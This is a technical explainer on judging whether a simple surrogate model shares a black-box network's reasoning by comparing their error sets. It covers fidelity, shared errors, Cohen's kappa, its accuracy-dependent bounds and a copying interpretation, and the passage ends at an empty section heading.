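# Comparing the errors of a surrogate model and a black-box model as a test of shared reasoning

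## Surrogate models, decision rules and error sets

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that people use to explain a complicated one, usually a neural network. Researchers call the complicated model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its weights how it gets from one to the other. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a linear formula or a rule list, which is a short sequence of if-then rules tried in order until one applies.

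Suppose that a network sorts 1,000 test inputs into two classes and gets 900 right, while a list of only a few rules gets 890 of the same 1,000 right. A short list that does nearly as well as the network must have captured most of what matters for the task. Someone might therefore claim that the list shows how the network decides, but it is less clear whether the list has captured what matters in the network.

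Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a short rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, although it is not a neural network. Rudin offers the list as a replacement for COMPAS and does not claim that COMPAS works the same way. This seems right, because similar accuracy supports replacing one model with another much more strongly than it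 supports concluding that they work alike.

### Two ways to obtain a surrogate

A surrogate learns from inputs paired with either the true answers or the network's answers. Switching from the true answers to the network's is a small change in practice. In *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, the programmer turns an ordinary tree into a surrogate for a network by replacing the original class labels with the network's predicted labels.

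A rule list trained on the true labels is built without using the network. It shows that a readable model can achieve roughly that list's accuracy using only the features in its rules. Any resemblance to the network comes from the task and the data that both models learned from.

In the more usual sense of the word, a surrogate is a model trained on the network's outputs, including its mistakes. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) define surrogates this way in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, and warn that the surrogate is still a distinct model from the black box. Because the surrogate is meant to describe the network, it should reproduce the network's wrong labels too.

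Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an early algorithm for approximating a trained network with a decision tree, in the mid-1990s. The network first labels all the training examples. TREPAN then grows the tree, always expanding the branch where a further split is expected to increase agreement with the network most. Few training examples reach the deeper branches, which makes choosing a split there unreliable. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs that satisfy the conditions along the branch and has the network label them, so that it considers at least 1,000 instances before choosing a split. A learner that depends on true labels cannot do this, because the true labels of generated inputs are unknown.

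In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained both kinds of surrogate as additive models, in which a reader can plot what each feature contributes to the prediction. They trained a "mimic model" on a black box's risk scores and an "outcome model" on what actually happened. One of their test cases was a Chicago Police score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data contained 16 features, and the police had said which eight the score used. The mimic model gave no importance to the eight unused features, but the outcome model gave them some because they carry information about who gets involved in shootings. Anyone who read the outcome model as an explanation of the police score would have wrongly concluded that the score used those features.

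This was a favourable test for the mimic model because the data included everything that the score used. Available data often omit some of what a score uses. When Tan and colleagues studied COMPAS, their statistical test indicated that the data probably lacked one or more features that COMPAS relies on. A mimic model trained on such data can use only whatever proxies for the missing features the data contain.

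One can also make the opposite mistake of taking a faithful mimic for a good account of the task. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models of medical insurance costs: a network, a linear model trained on the same data, and a second linear model trained on the network's predictions. The second linear model matched the network closely, with an R² (the share of variation in the target that the predictions account for) of 0.92. On the true costs, however, it scored only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the linear model trained directly on the data and 0.87 for the network. The size of the gap between the linear models is somewhat suspicious. If both were least-squares fits on ample data, the mimic could fall that far behind only if most of the network's remaining error were linear in the inputs, and training should have removed such error. The direction of the result is still plausible,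 and it fits the Chicago case in showing that a model of the network and a model of the task are different things, even when both are readable and good.

### Accuracy, fidelity and error sets

The two kinds of surrogate have different targets, so they need different scores. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, score every explanation twice, once against the true outcome and once against the black box's output.

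For a classifier, the corresponding scores are accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true label. In the opening example, it is 90% for the network and 89% for the rule list. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the black-box model, whether or not that output is correct. A model's error set is the set of test inputs that it gets wrong. The network's error set has 100 members and the rule list's has 110.

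The two accuracies do not fix the fidelity. To find it, someone has to go through the inputs one at a time and compare. Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | Rule list right | Rule list wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Network wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The two models agree on 830 + 40 = 870 inputs, so fidelity is 87%. Their error sets have 40 inputs in common.

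In a task with only two classes, the number of shared errors can be calculated from the two error counts and the number of disagreements. If both models are wrong on an input, they must give the same answer, so they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. This happens on 130 inputs. The sum of the error counts includes each disagreement once and each shared error twice, so the number of shared errors is (100 + 110 − 130) / 2 = 40.

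The same arithmetic works on published results that report only accuracy and fidelity. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on datasets that included DNA sequences and voting records from the US Congress. The first task was to recognise promoters (the stretches at which a cell starts to read a gene), and the second was to tell members of the two parties apart. On both tasks, the tree's accuracy was within about three percentage points of the network's.

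| | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Both wrong (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters (468 examples) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 3.8% |
| Voting (435 examples) | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 6.5% |

The tree was wrong on roughly 28 of the 34 examples that the network got wrong on the voting data, and on roughly 18 of 44 on the promoter data. These counts are small and derived from rounded averages, so they support only tentative conclusions. The same procedure produced both trees, and their accuracy looks similar, but the voting tree shares a much larger proportion of its network's errors. The promoter tree matches the true class of the DNA more often (87.6%) than it matches the network's prediction (85.7%), which is awkward for a model meant to describe the network.

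With three or more classes, the surrogate and the network can both be wrong on the same input but give different wrong labels. The input then belongs to both error sets, but fidelity counts it as a disagreement. A comparison should therefore also check the surrogate's fidelity on errors, meaning whether it reproduces the network's particular wrong answers.

### Same decision rule, same algorithm

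The claim that the rule list "shows how the network decides" may mean either of two things, and the phrase "same logic" does not distinguish between them.

The weaker claim is that the two models implement the same decision rule. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compares the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks, defines a decision rule as a function from inputs to outputs. Two models have the same decision rule if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. The stronger claim is that they also compute the output with the same algorithm, which Geirhos and colleagues call a strategy.

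Their example is sorting. Quicksort picks one item from a list, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and then does the same to each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves separately and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both return the same sorted list for any list of numbers, so they are two algorithms that implement one decision rule. An observer could not tell which was running from any number of inputs and outputs, though running time, which is not part of the output, might distinguish them. A procedure that shuffles the list at random could usually be distinguished from both on the first trial.

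Taken literally, the claim of a shared decision rule is already false in the opening example, since the rule list and the network disagree on 130 inputs. Rudin points out that some disagreement is bound to happen, because a readable model that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. So the claim has to mean that the two rules are approximately the same over some range of inputs, and its meaning depends heavily on that range. A July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from equivalence over the whole domain, with intermediate requirements possible. A test set of 1,000 inputs measures only fidelity on those inputs.

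When features are correlated, two models can make similar predictions using different decision rules. Rudin describes a hypothetical black box that predicts arrest from age and criminal history, in a population where both correlate with race. A surrogate that uses race directly could reproduce most of the predictions. Changing only a person's recorded race could change the surrogate's output but could not change the black box's. An ordinary test set contains few inputs that would reveal this difference.

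Recent evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one language model can stand in for another, extending the word "surrogate" to models that are not readable. The study gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes. It then deleted the text one sentence at a time and recorded how far the answer moved. For the median pair of models, one model's leanings accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of the deletions on one model accounted for only about 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Chlenski and colleagues interpret this as agreement on answers without agreement on reasons. A more cautious interpretation, which requires no claim about the models' internals, is that a passage with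 a sentence missing is just another input, so the lower figure is evidence that the models' decision rules diverge away from the original questions. The gap also narrows when only questions with the same correct answer are compared, and it can reverse where both models are right, which suggests that part of the 72% arises simply because both models find the right answer.

The claim that a surrogate and a black box share an algorithm is harder to test, and the usual way of building surrogates does not try to reproduce the algorithm. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of methods that combine neural networks with decision trees, use the term "pedagogical" for techniques such as TREPAN that treat the network as a black box and learn only from its inputs and outputs. "Decompositional" techniques use the network's internal connections instead. A pedagogical surrogate would be the same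 whether it was trained on the outputs of quicksort or mergesort. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, accepts this limit but still defends such surrogates. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs it. In these terms, Páez holds that users can learn from rule lists and small trees about what the network computes, but not about its algorithm. That may well be enough for a loan applicant or a doctor, but not for someone who wants to know what the network will do on inputs unlike any it has processed, because two algorithms that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on others.

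In one sense, a network never runs the same algorithm as a rule list, since it multiplies and adds thousands of numbers where the list checks a few conditions in order. A sensible version of the stronger claim has to ignore that difference. One such version is that some quantity in the network tracks "more than three prior offences" and affects the output as the list prescribes.

Models that run the same algorithm with the same settings implement the same decision rule, so evidence against a shared rule is also evidence against a shared algorithm. But models that share a rule may still run different algorithms, just as different sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list. This is why Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. The network gets 100 inputs wrong and the rule list gets 110 wrong. What can we learn from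 comparing these two sets about whether the models share a decision rule, and can we learn anything about whether they share an algorithm?

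## Why equal accuracy does not show equal reasoning, and why errors say more

Two models' accuracies limit how far their errors can overlap but do not determine the exact overlap. If two models are each 90% accurate on 1,000 inputs, each makes 100 errors. Those errors may fall on the same inputs, on entirely different inputs, or partly overlap, so the number of inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can range from 0 to 200. In a task with two classes, fidelity can therefore range from 100% down to 80%.

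*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a general version of the upper limit for tasks with two classes. Two models can conflict only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share of conflicts cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. This limit falls as accuracy rises. Two models with 99% accuracy can conflict on at most 20 of 1,000 inputs, so their fidelity is at least 98% even if they never make the same mistake.

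A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity and reproduce none of the black-box model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits from the language model GPT-2 small on choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Circuits are small parts of a network that researchers isolate as a proposed explanation of some behaviour. Four circuits agreed with the full network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one test set, the network made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could have reproduced none of them and still had a fidelity of 99%.

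Marx and colleagues also give an example in which models conflict as much as their accuracy allows. It has 100 data points with two yes-or-no features, and 25 points for each combination of the features. The true label is positive when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, and the best ones get three, which is an accuracy of 75%. There are four ways to do this:

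| Rule: predict positive... | Combination it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| if at least one feature is present | both present |
| only if the second is present without the first | only the first present |
| only if the first is present without the second | only the second present |
| unless both are present | neither present |

Any two of these rules disagree on 50 of the 100 points. They are equally accurate, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, but knowing which 25 points a model got wrong is enough to identify its rule.

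### Two models that read different features

Now suppose that two features each match a two-valued label on 90% of inputs. Suppose also that they are independent given the label: once we know the label, learning that one feature matches it makes a match in the other neither more nor less likely. Model A outputs the first feature and model B outputs the second. Both are 90% accurate. Over 1,000 inputs, the expected results are:

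| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| A wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The models disagree on about 180 inputs and share about 10 errors. Someone who offered B as a surrogate for A could report equal accuracy and a fidelity of 82%, although B does not use the only feature that A uses. The fidelity is high only because both features correlate with the correct answer.

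If B used the first feature instead, it would match A on every input. The number of shared correct answers would rise by a ninth, from 810 to 900, while shared errors would rise tenfold, from 10 to 100. Shared errors are thus much more sensitive than shared correct answers to whether the two models use the same feature.

### Equally accurate models with different rules

These examples are artificial, and real data might leave less room for different rules. Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models of almost equal accuracy make conflicting predictions on the same problem. In COMPAS data on reoffending from the news organisation ProPublica, they found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, at least one classifier within that margin reversed the best one's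 prediction. They deliberately searched for the largest possible conflict, so two classifiers produced by ordinary training may well conflict less.

A related idea concerns behaviour on new kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine this difference but not β and D separately.

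Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. A β of 0.3 with 5 infectious days fits (0.3 − 0.2), and so does a β of 0.15 with 20 infectious days (0.15 − 0.05). If nothing else changes, about 6% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. The two fitted models make nearly the same predictions for the early weeks, and therefore nearly the same errors, so comparing their errors in those weeks would not distinguish them.

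D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in large networks too. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images on average. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

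The copies also have much in common. The average pair disagreed on 16% of the images, but would have disagreed on at least 36% if their errors had been independent. Pairs disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, but accuracy there was only 26%, so the copies had far more errors to disagree about.

The case most relevant to decision rules comes from language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifying layer. On 9,815 test pairs of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

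McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a diagnostic set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy across the runs ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object like this, and from 5% to 55% over all the pairs on which the shortcut fails.

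A run that scores 0% on the swapped pairs gives the shortcut's answer every time, while a run that scores 66% gives it about a third of the time. The better runs have not fully mastered syntax, since guessing would give 50%. The runs behaved fairly consistently on five of the six main categories in HANS, but the variation in the remaining category does seem systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the runs by whether a path of well-performing models connects their weights. These groups were essentially the same as those based on the HANS scores.

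Comparing errors can distinguish two rules only if the test includes enough inputs on which the rules give different answers. On the ordinary test pairs, two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Given their accuracies, the average pair of runs must have shared more than three quarters of its errors. Someone who compared errors only on these test pairs would probably have concluded that the runs followed nearly the same rule.

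Newer language models of broadly similar accuracy also differ in what they get wrong. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 disciplines, and 17–32% of those in GPQA, which covers expert-level science. The accuracies in this group were not all equal, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. As a rough comparison, two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on at least 42% of questions, so the errors of the models in the study are probably not independent, although the models are not interchangeable.

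Yang and Wang infer that the models differ systematically in how they reason, because the prompts were fixed and the answers were chosen without randomness. Random sampling therefore can't explain the different answers, but two models with similar reasoning could still answer a question differently if both were close to undecided.

Their simulation of a drug trial shows more clearly why the error set matters. Two simulated annotators search patient notes for an adverse reaction, each with an accuracy of about 94%. The first misses 25% of the real reactions among treated patients and 1% among the others, while the second misses 3% and 30%, respectively. The estimated effect of the drug on reactions is 0.37 with the first annotator and 1.43 with the second, when the true value is 1. Sorting the errors by treatment group would reveal the difference between the annotators, which can't be seen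 from their accuracies.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, ran a more controlled test. They trained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the random seed. The final losses (the quantity that training minimises) fell within a 5% band. They then trained each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

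On new examples of the same kind, the median model got 89% right. On examples that mixed cities from the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. The two accuracies were moderately correlated (r = 0.51), but many models that did well on familiar examples failed on mixed ones. The task was synthetic and the models were small, so the results are only indirect evidence about large models.

### Why a shared error is stronger evidence than a shared success

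Suppose the network and the surrogate both get an input wrong. If the surrogate copies the network's rule, it errs wherever the network errs, so the probability that it errs on this input is 1. If the surrogate is an unrelated model with 90% accuracy whose errors are independent of the network's, the probability is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now think copying ten times as likely as independence.

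If both models get the input right, the probabilities are 1 and 0.9, and the ratio is only about 1.1. Accuracy alone explains this agreement, because any competent model gets most answers right whatever rule it follows. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies conflicting predictions among equally good models, notes that models necessarily agree more often when more of them are correct. For the same reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the similarity of two models by how often they agree when both are wrong.

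The contrast grows with accuracy:

| Accuracy of the independent model | Ratio for a shared error | Ratio for a shared correct answer | Shared correct answers that equal one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.67 | about 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.11 | about 22 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.01 | about 458 |

Shared correct answers still provide some evidence because there are so many of them. If a surrogate matched a 90% accurate network on all 1,000 inputs, the 100 shared errors would provide about 70% of the total evidence, measured by the logarithms of the ratios, and the 900 shared correct answers would provide the rest.

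Scholars who study hand-copied texts use the same reasoning. Two manuscripts that preserve the correct wording of a passage may descend from the original independently. If both leave out the same line or contain the same odd misspelling, one scribe probably copied the other's manuscript, or both copied one that already contained the mistake. Scholars give less weight to mistakes that two scribes could easily make on their own.

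Shared errors between models need a similar discount. The ratio of 10 holds only if an unrelated model's errors are independent of the network's, and it is probably too high for most real shared errors because some inputs are hard for nearly every model. For example, all 100 BERT runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs wrong, so an error on one of those pairs is almost no evidence of which run a surrogate resembles. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also finds that language models' errors are correlated, and more strongly for accurate models and for models from the same developer. Multiplying the ratios across inputs also requires each input to add new evidence, which near-duplicates in a test set would not do.

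The copying hypothesis also needs loosening, because a single disagreement rules out exact copying. Suppose instead that a 90% accurate surrogate shares 80 of the network's 100 errors and makes 20 others of its own. The likelihood ratio for copying over independence is now 8 for each shared error, about 1.09 for each shared correct answer, and about 0.22 for each disagreement, or 4.5 to 1 against copying. In the two-feature example, the 180 disagreements outweigh the shared errors and shared correct answers, so the calculation correctly favours independence by a very large margin.

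The rule list that shared 40 of its network's 100 errors fits neither loose copying nor independence well. It disagreed with the network on 130 inputs, and the same ratios again favour independence over loose copying. But independent models with those accuracies would share only about 11 errors. It would be more useful here to measure how far the overlap exceeds what the two accuracies would produce by chance than to choose between copying and independence.

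## Measuring the overlap between two error sets

Suppose that someone has built two surrogates for the same network. The network gets 100 of 1,000 test inputs wrong and each surrogate gets 120 wrong, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either surrogate. Checking the inputs one at a time gives these counts:

| | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 840 | 60 | 792 | 108 |
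| Network wrong | 40 | 60 | 88 | 12 |

The two columns for each surrogate form a two-by-two table like the earlier one for the rule list. If the error counts are known, any one cell determines the other three. Surrogate A shares 60 errors with the network, so the network made its other 40 errors alone, A made its other 60 alone, and both models got the remaining 840 inputs right.

Surrogate B shares only 12 of the network's 100 errors. B gets 12% of all inputs wrong, so we would expect about 12 shared errors even if its errors were unrelated to the network's. Surrogate A shares five times as many.

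### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure starts from observed agreement, which is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong. This is (840 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.900 for A and (792 + 12) / 1,000 = 0.804 for B. In a task with two classes, observed agreement is the same as fidelity. With more classes it can be higher than fidelity, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Detecting that difference requires comparing the models' answers directly.

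Next comes the agreement that two independent models would reach by chance. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, they are both right with probability p1·p2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

For the network and either surrogate, this is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.792 + 0.012 = 0.804. Cohen's kappa, written κ, expresses the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest excess that perfect agreement would give:

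κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For A, κ = (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.096 / 0.196, or about 0.49. For B, the observed and expected agreement are equal, so κ is 0. A positive κ means the models fail together more often than independent models would, and a negative κ means they fail together less often.

Geirhos and colleagues call κ "error consistency" when it is applied to right and wrong outcomes. They admit that the name may sound imprecise, since κ also counts the inputs that both models get right, but defend it because the few errors of accurate models are the most informative trials. Rearranging the formula gives another reason to accept the name. With S shared errors, E shared errors expected by chance, and M as the average of the two error counts,

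κ = (S − E) / (M − E).

For the network and A, this is (60 − 12) / (110 − 12) = 48 / 98, or 0.49 again. With the accuracies fixed, κ depends only on the number of shared errors, and here each additional shared error raises it by about 0.01.

The rule list from the earlier example, which made 110 errors and shared 40 of the network's 100, has a κ of (40 − 11) / (105 − 11), or about 0.31. The published results for TREPAN's trees give a κ of about 0.74 on the voting data and 0.27 on the promoter data, so the trees for the two datasets differ far more in κ, which corrects for chance agreement, than in fidelity. Both values are rough because they come from rough error counts.

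### From hearing tests to neural networks

The idea of comparing responses one trial at a time comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In 1964, David Green argued that a theory of hearing should predict a listener's response to each sound as well as the percentage of correct responses. He called this "molecular psychophysics". According to Geirhos and colleagues, Green also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to judge models of perception once the models became more advanced.

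Wright and Saberi (1999), in *Strategies used to detect auditory signals in small sets of random maskers*, explain two related terms from Green. "Molar" experiments average over many different trials, which obscures performance on any one of them. "Quasimolecular" experiments repeat the same sounds and analyse the responses to each sound separately. Wright and Saberi used the second approach with four listeners, who had to say which of two intervals contained a faint tone. Each interval also contained one of ten fixed combinations of distracting tones. When the target tone was quiet and the two intervals had different distractors, most listeners relied more on the distractors than on the target. An overall average would have shown that the task was hard but would not have revealed this strategy.

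In experiments of this kind, a listener who hears the same trial twice typically gives the same response only about three times in four, compared with half the time for someone pressing one of two buttons at random. Even a perfect model of the listener's strategy therefore could not predict every response. Unlike the listener, a trained network and a rule list normally give the same answer whenever they receive the same input, so this kind of random variation does not explain a low κ between them.

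The correction for chance comes separately from the study of human raters, such as two doctors who classify the same patients. Early studies reported only the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee and colleagues, 1999) explains that this proportion includes agreement that would occur even if the raters' classifications were unrelated. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed κ in 1960 to correct for it. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are independent. Surrogate B is a more extreme case, with 80.4% agreement and no relationship between the errors.

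In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied Cohen's formula to trial-by-trial records of whether people and image-recognition networks were right. Earlier comparisons often used confusion matrices, which count how often a model mistakes each class for each other class. These pool all the images in a class, so two models can have identical confusion matrices even if they never misclassify the same image. The new measure is still in use, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) defines it from the same counts.

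Applying κ to outcomes is different from applying it to the models' labels, as Cohen did with his raters. Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and the network and surrogate B each predict each class half the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 50% of inputs. Against that baseline, B's 80.4% agreement with the network gives a κ of (0.804 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.61. The observed agreement is the same as before, but the baseline no longer accounts for both models usually being right. Readers of a paper about surrogates should therefore check whether its κ was calculated from labels or from outcomes.

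### Simpler measures of overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of shared errors divided by the number of inputs that at least one model got wrong. For A it is 60 / 160, or 0.375, and for B it is 12 / 208, or about 0.06. A simpler measure is the share of the network's errors on which the surrogate is also wrong, which is 60% for A and 12% for B. Both measures leave out the inputs that both models got right, and both are easy to explain to someone who doesn't know κ.

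Neither measure has a fixed value for unrelated models. If two models are each right half the time and their errors are independent, then on 1,000 inputs both should be wrong on about 250, and at least one should be wrong on about 750. Their Jaccard index is about 0.33, close to A's, even though it results only from their high error rates.

The share of errors reproduced is even easier to inflate, because it doesn't count the surrogate's additional errors. A surrogate that got 600 inputs wrong at random would reproduce on average 60 of the network's 100 errors, as many as A does, and one that was always wrong would reproduce all 100.

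| | A | B | Random surrogate with 600 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| Network's errors reproduced | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Jaccard index | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| κ | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

κ loses information too. Consider a surrogate that makes only 50 errors, all of which the network also makes, and another that makes 200 errors, including all 100 of the network's. The first has a κ of about 0.64 and the second a κ of about 0.62. One misses half of the network's failures and adds none, while the other catches every failure and adds 100 that the network does not have. Someone who wants to use the surrogate to predict where the network will fail would care a great deal about the difference. The safest course is to report all four cells of the table, from which a reader can calculate any of these measures.

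### Limits set by accuracy

κ corrects for the agreement that accuracy produces by chance, but its possible values still depend on accuracy. Two models can both be wrong at most as often as the more accurate one is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement must therefore lie between |p1 + p2 − 1| and 1 − |p1 − p2|. For a network with 100 errors and a surrogate with 120, these limits are 0.78 and 0.98. Putting them into the formula gives a κ between about −0.12 and 0.90.

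Surrogate A's value of 0.49 should therefore be judged against a maximum of 0.90. The maximum falls quickly as the accuracies move apart:

| Surrogate's errors in 1,000 inputs (network makes 100) | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 120 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.20 |

A surrogate with 300 errors can reach a κ of only 0.41 even if it reproduces every one of the network's failures. This low value is partly appropriate, since such a surrogate disagrees with the network on 200 other inputs. But a reader cannot tell from the value alone whether the surrogate missed the network's errors or added many of its own. Scales that label κ values "moderate" or "substantial" don't account for these limits, so they are of little help here.

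A difference in accuracy can greatly limit κ in real experiments. In one of the image experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, people averaged about 78% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 18%. Given that gap, the average κ between the people and the network could not have exceeded about 0.12, and the reported value was 0.07. This κ correctly describes how their outcomes compare, but it is low mostly because their accuracies differ, and reading it as if the maximum were 1 would be a mistake.

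If exactly one model is perfect, κ is 0 however accurate the other is. The models share no errors and none would be expected by chance, so observed and expected agreement are equal. If both models are perfect, expected agreement is 1 and κ is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. A κ of 0 can therefore mean either that two substantial error sets overlap only as much as expected by chance, as with surrogate B, or that one model made no errors. The error counts are needed to tell these cases apart.

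κ can reach −1 only if each model is right on exactly half the inputs and the two are never right on the same input. Two models with 90% accuracy that share no errors have a κ of about −0.11. A slightly negative κ between accurate models may therefore be close to the lowest possible value.

### κ as a probability of copying

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a simple model of copying. For each input, the second model copies the first model's outcome, right or wrong, with a fixed probability. Otherwise, its outcome is random, with its own success rate. If the two models are equally accurate, κ equals the probability of copying, so a κ of 0.49 corresponds to a 49% chance of copying on each input.

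Suppose both models are 90% accurate and the second copies the first half the time. For every 100 inputs the first model gets wrong, the second copies the error on 50. On the other 50 it has a 10% chance of failing independently, which adds 5. The models share 55 errors, so κ = (55 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.5. For any copying probability c, the models share 10 + 90c errors, so κ = c.

When the accuracies differ, κ also reflects the mismatch. Klein and colleagues show that

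κ = copying probability × f,

where f = [1 − p1² − (1 − p1)²] / (1 − expected agreement), and p1 is the accuracy of the model being copied. For surrogate A, the numerator is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18 and the denominator is 0.196, so f is about 0.92. Dividing 0.49 by 0.92 gives a copying probability of about 0.53.

The same number can be calculated from the two-by-two table. Surrogate A fails on 60% of the inputs that the network gets wrong and on 6.7% (60 of 900) of those it gets right, a difference of 53 percentage points. Under the copying model, the surrogate's own random failures are equally common in both groups, so the subtraction removes them and leaves the probability of copying. For the rule list that shared 40 errors, the difference is 40% − 7.8%, or about 0.32, which places the list between loose copying and independence.

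The correction matters more when the accuracies are further apart. The surrogate that makes 300 errors and reproduces all 100 of the network's has a κ of 0.41 but a copying probability of 0.78. The probability is still below 1 because the surrogate also fails on 22% of the inputs that the network gets right.

Unlike κ, the corrected value depends on which model is assumed to have copied the other. If the network copied surrogate A, the copying probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.53. When a surrogate is trained on a network's outputs, the network is the natural choice of source. Two models trained separately on the true labels have no obvious direction of copying, so reporting κ with the counts is probably better.

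The factor f is always 1 if the model being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments comparing networks with people use images that people classify correctly about half the time. κ then equals the copying probability regardless of the networks' accuracy, so a network no longer looks less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

"Copying" here is only a way to interpret the number. A copying probability of 0.53 does not mean that the surrogate consults the network or follows its rule on 53% of inputs, because any process that produced the same four counts would give the same probability. Two unconnected models could produce those counts if the same inputs were difficult for both. The copying model also describes only whether an answer is right, so a surrogate can "copy" a failure while giving a different wrong label.

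### Confidence intervals and the test against chance

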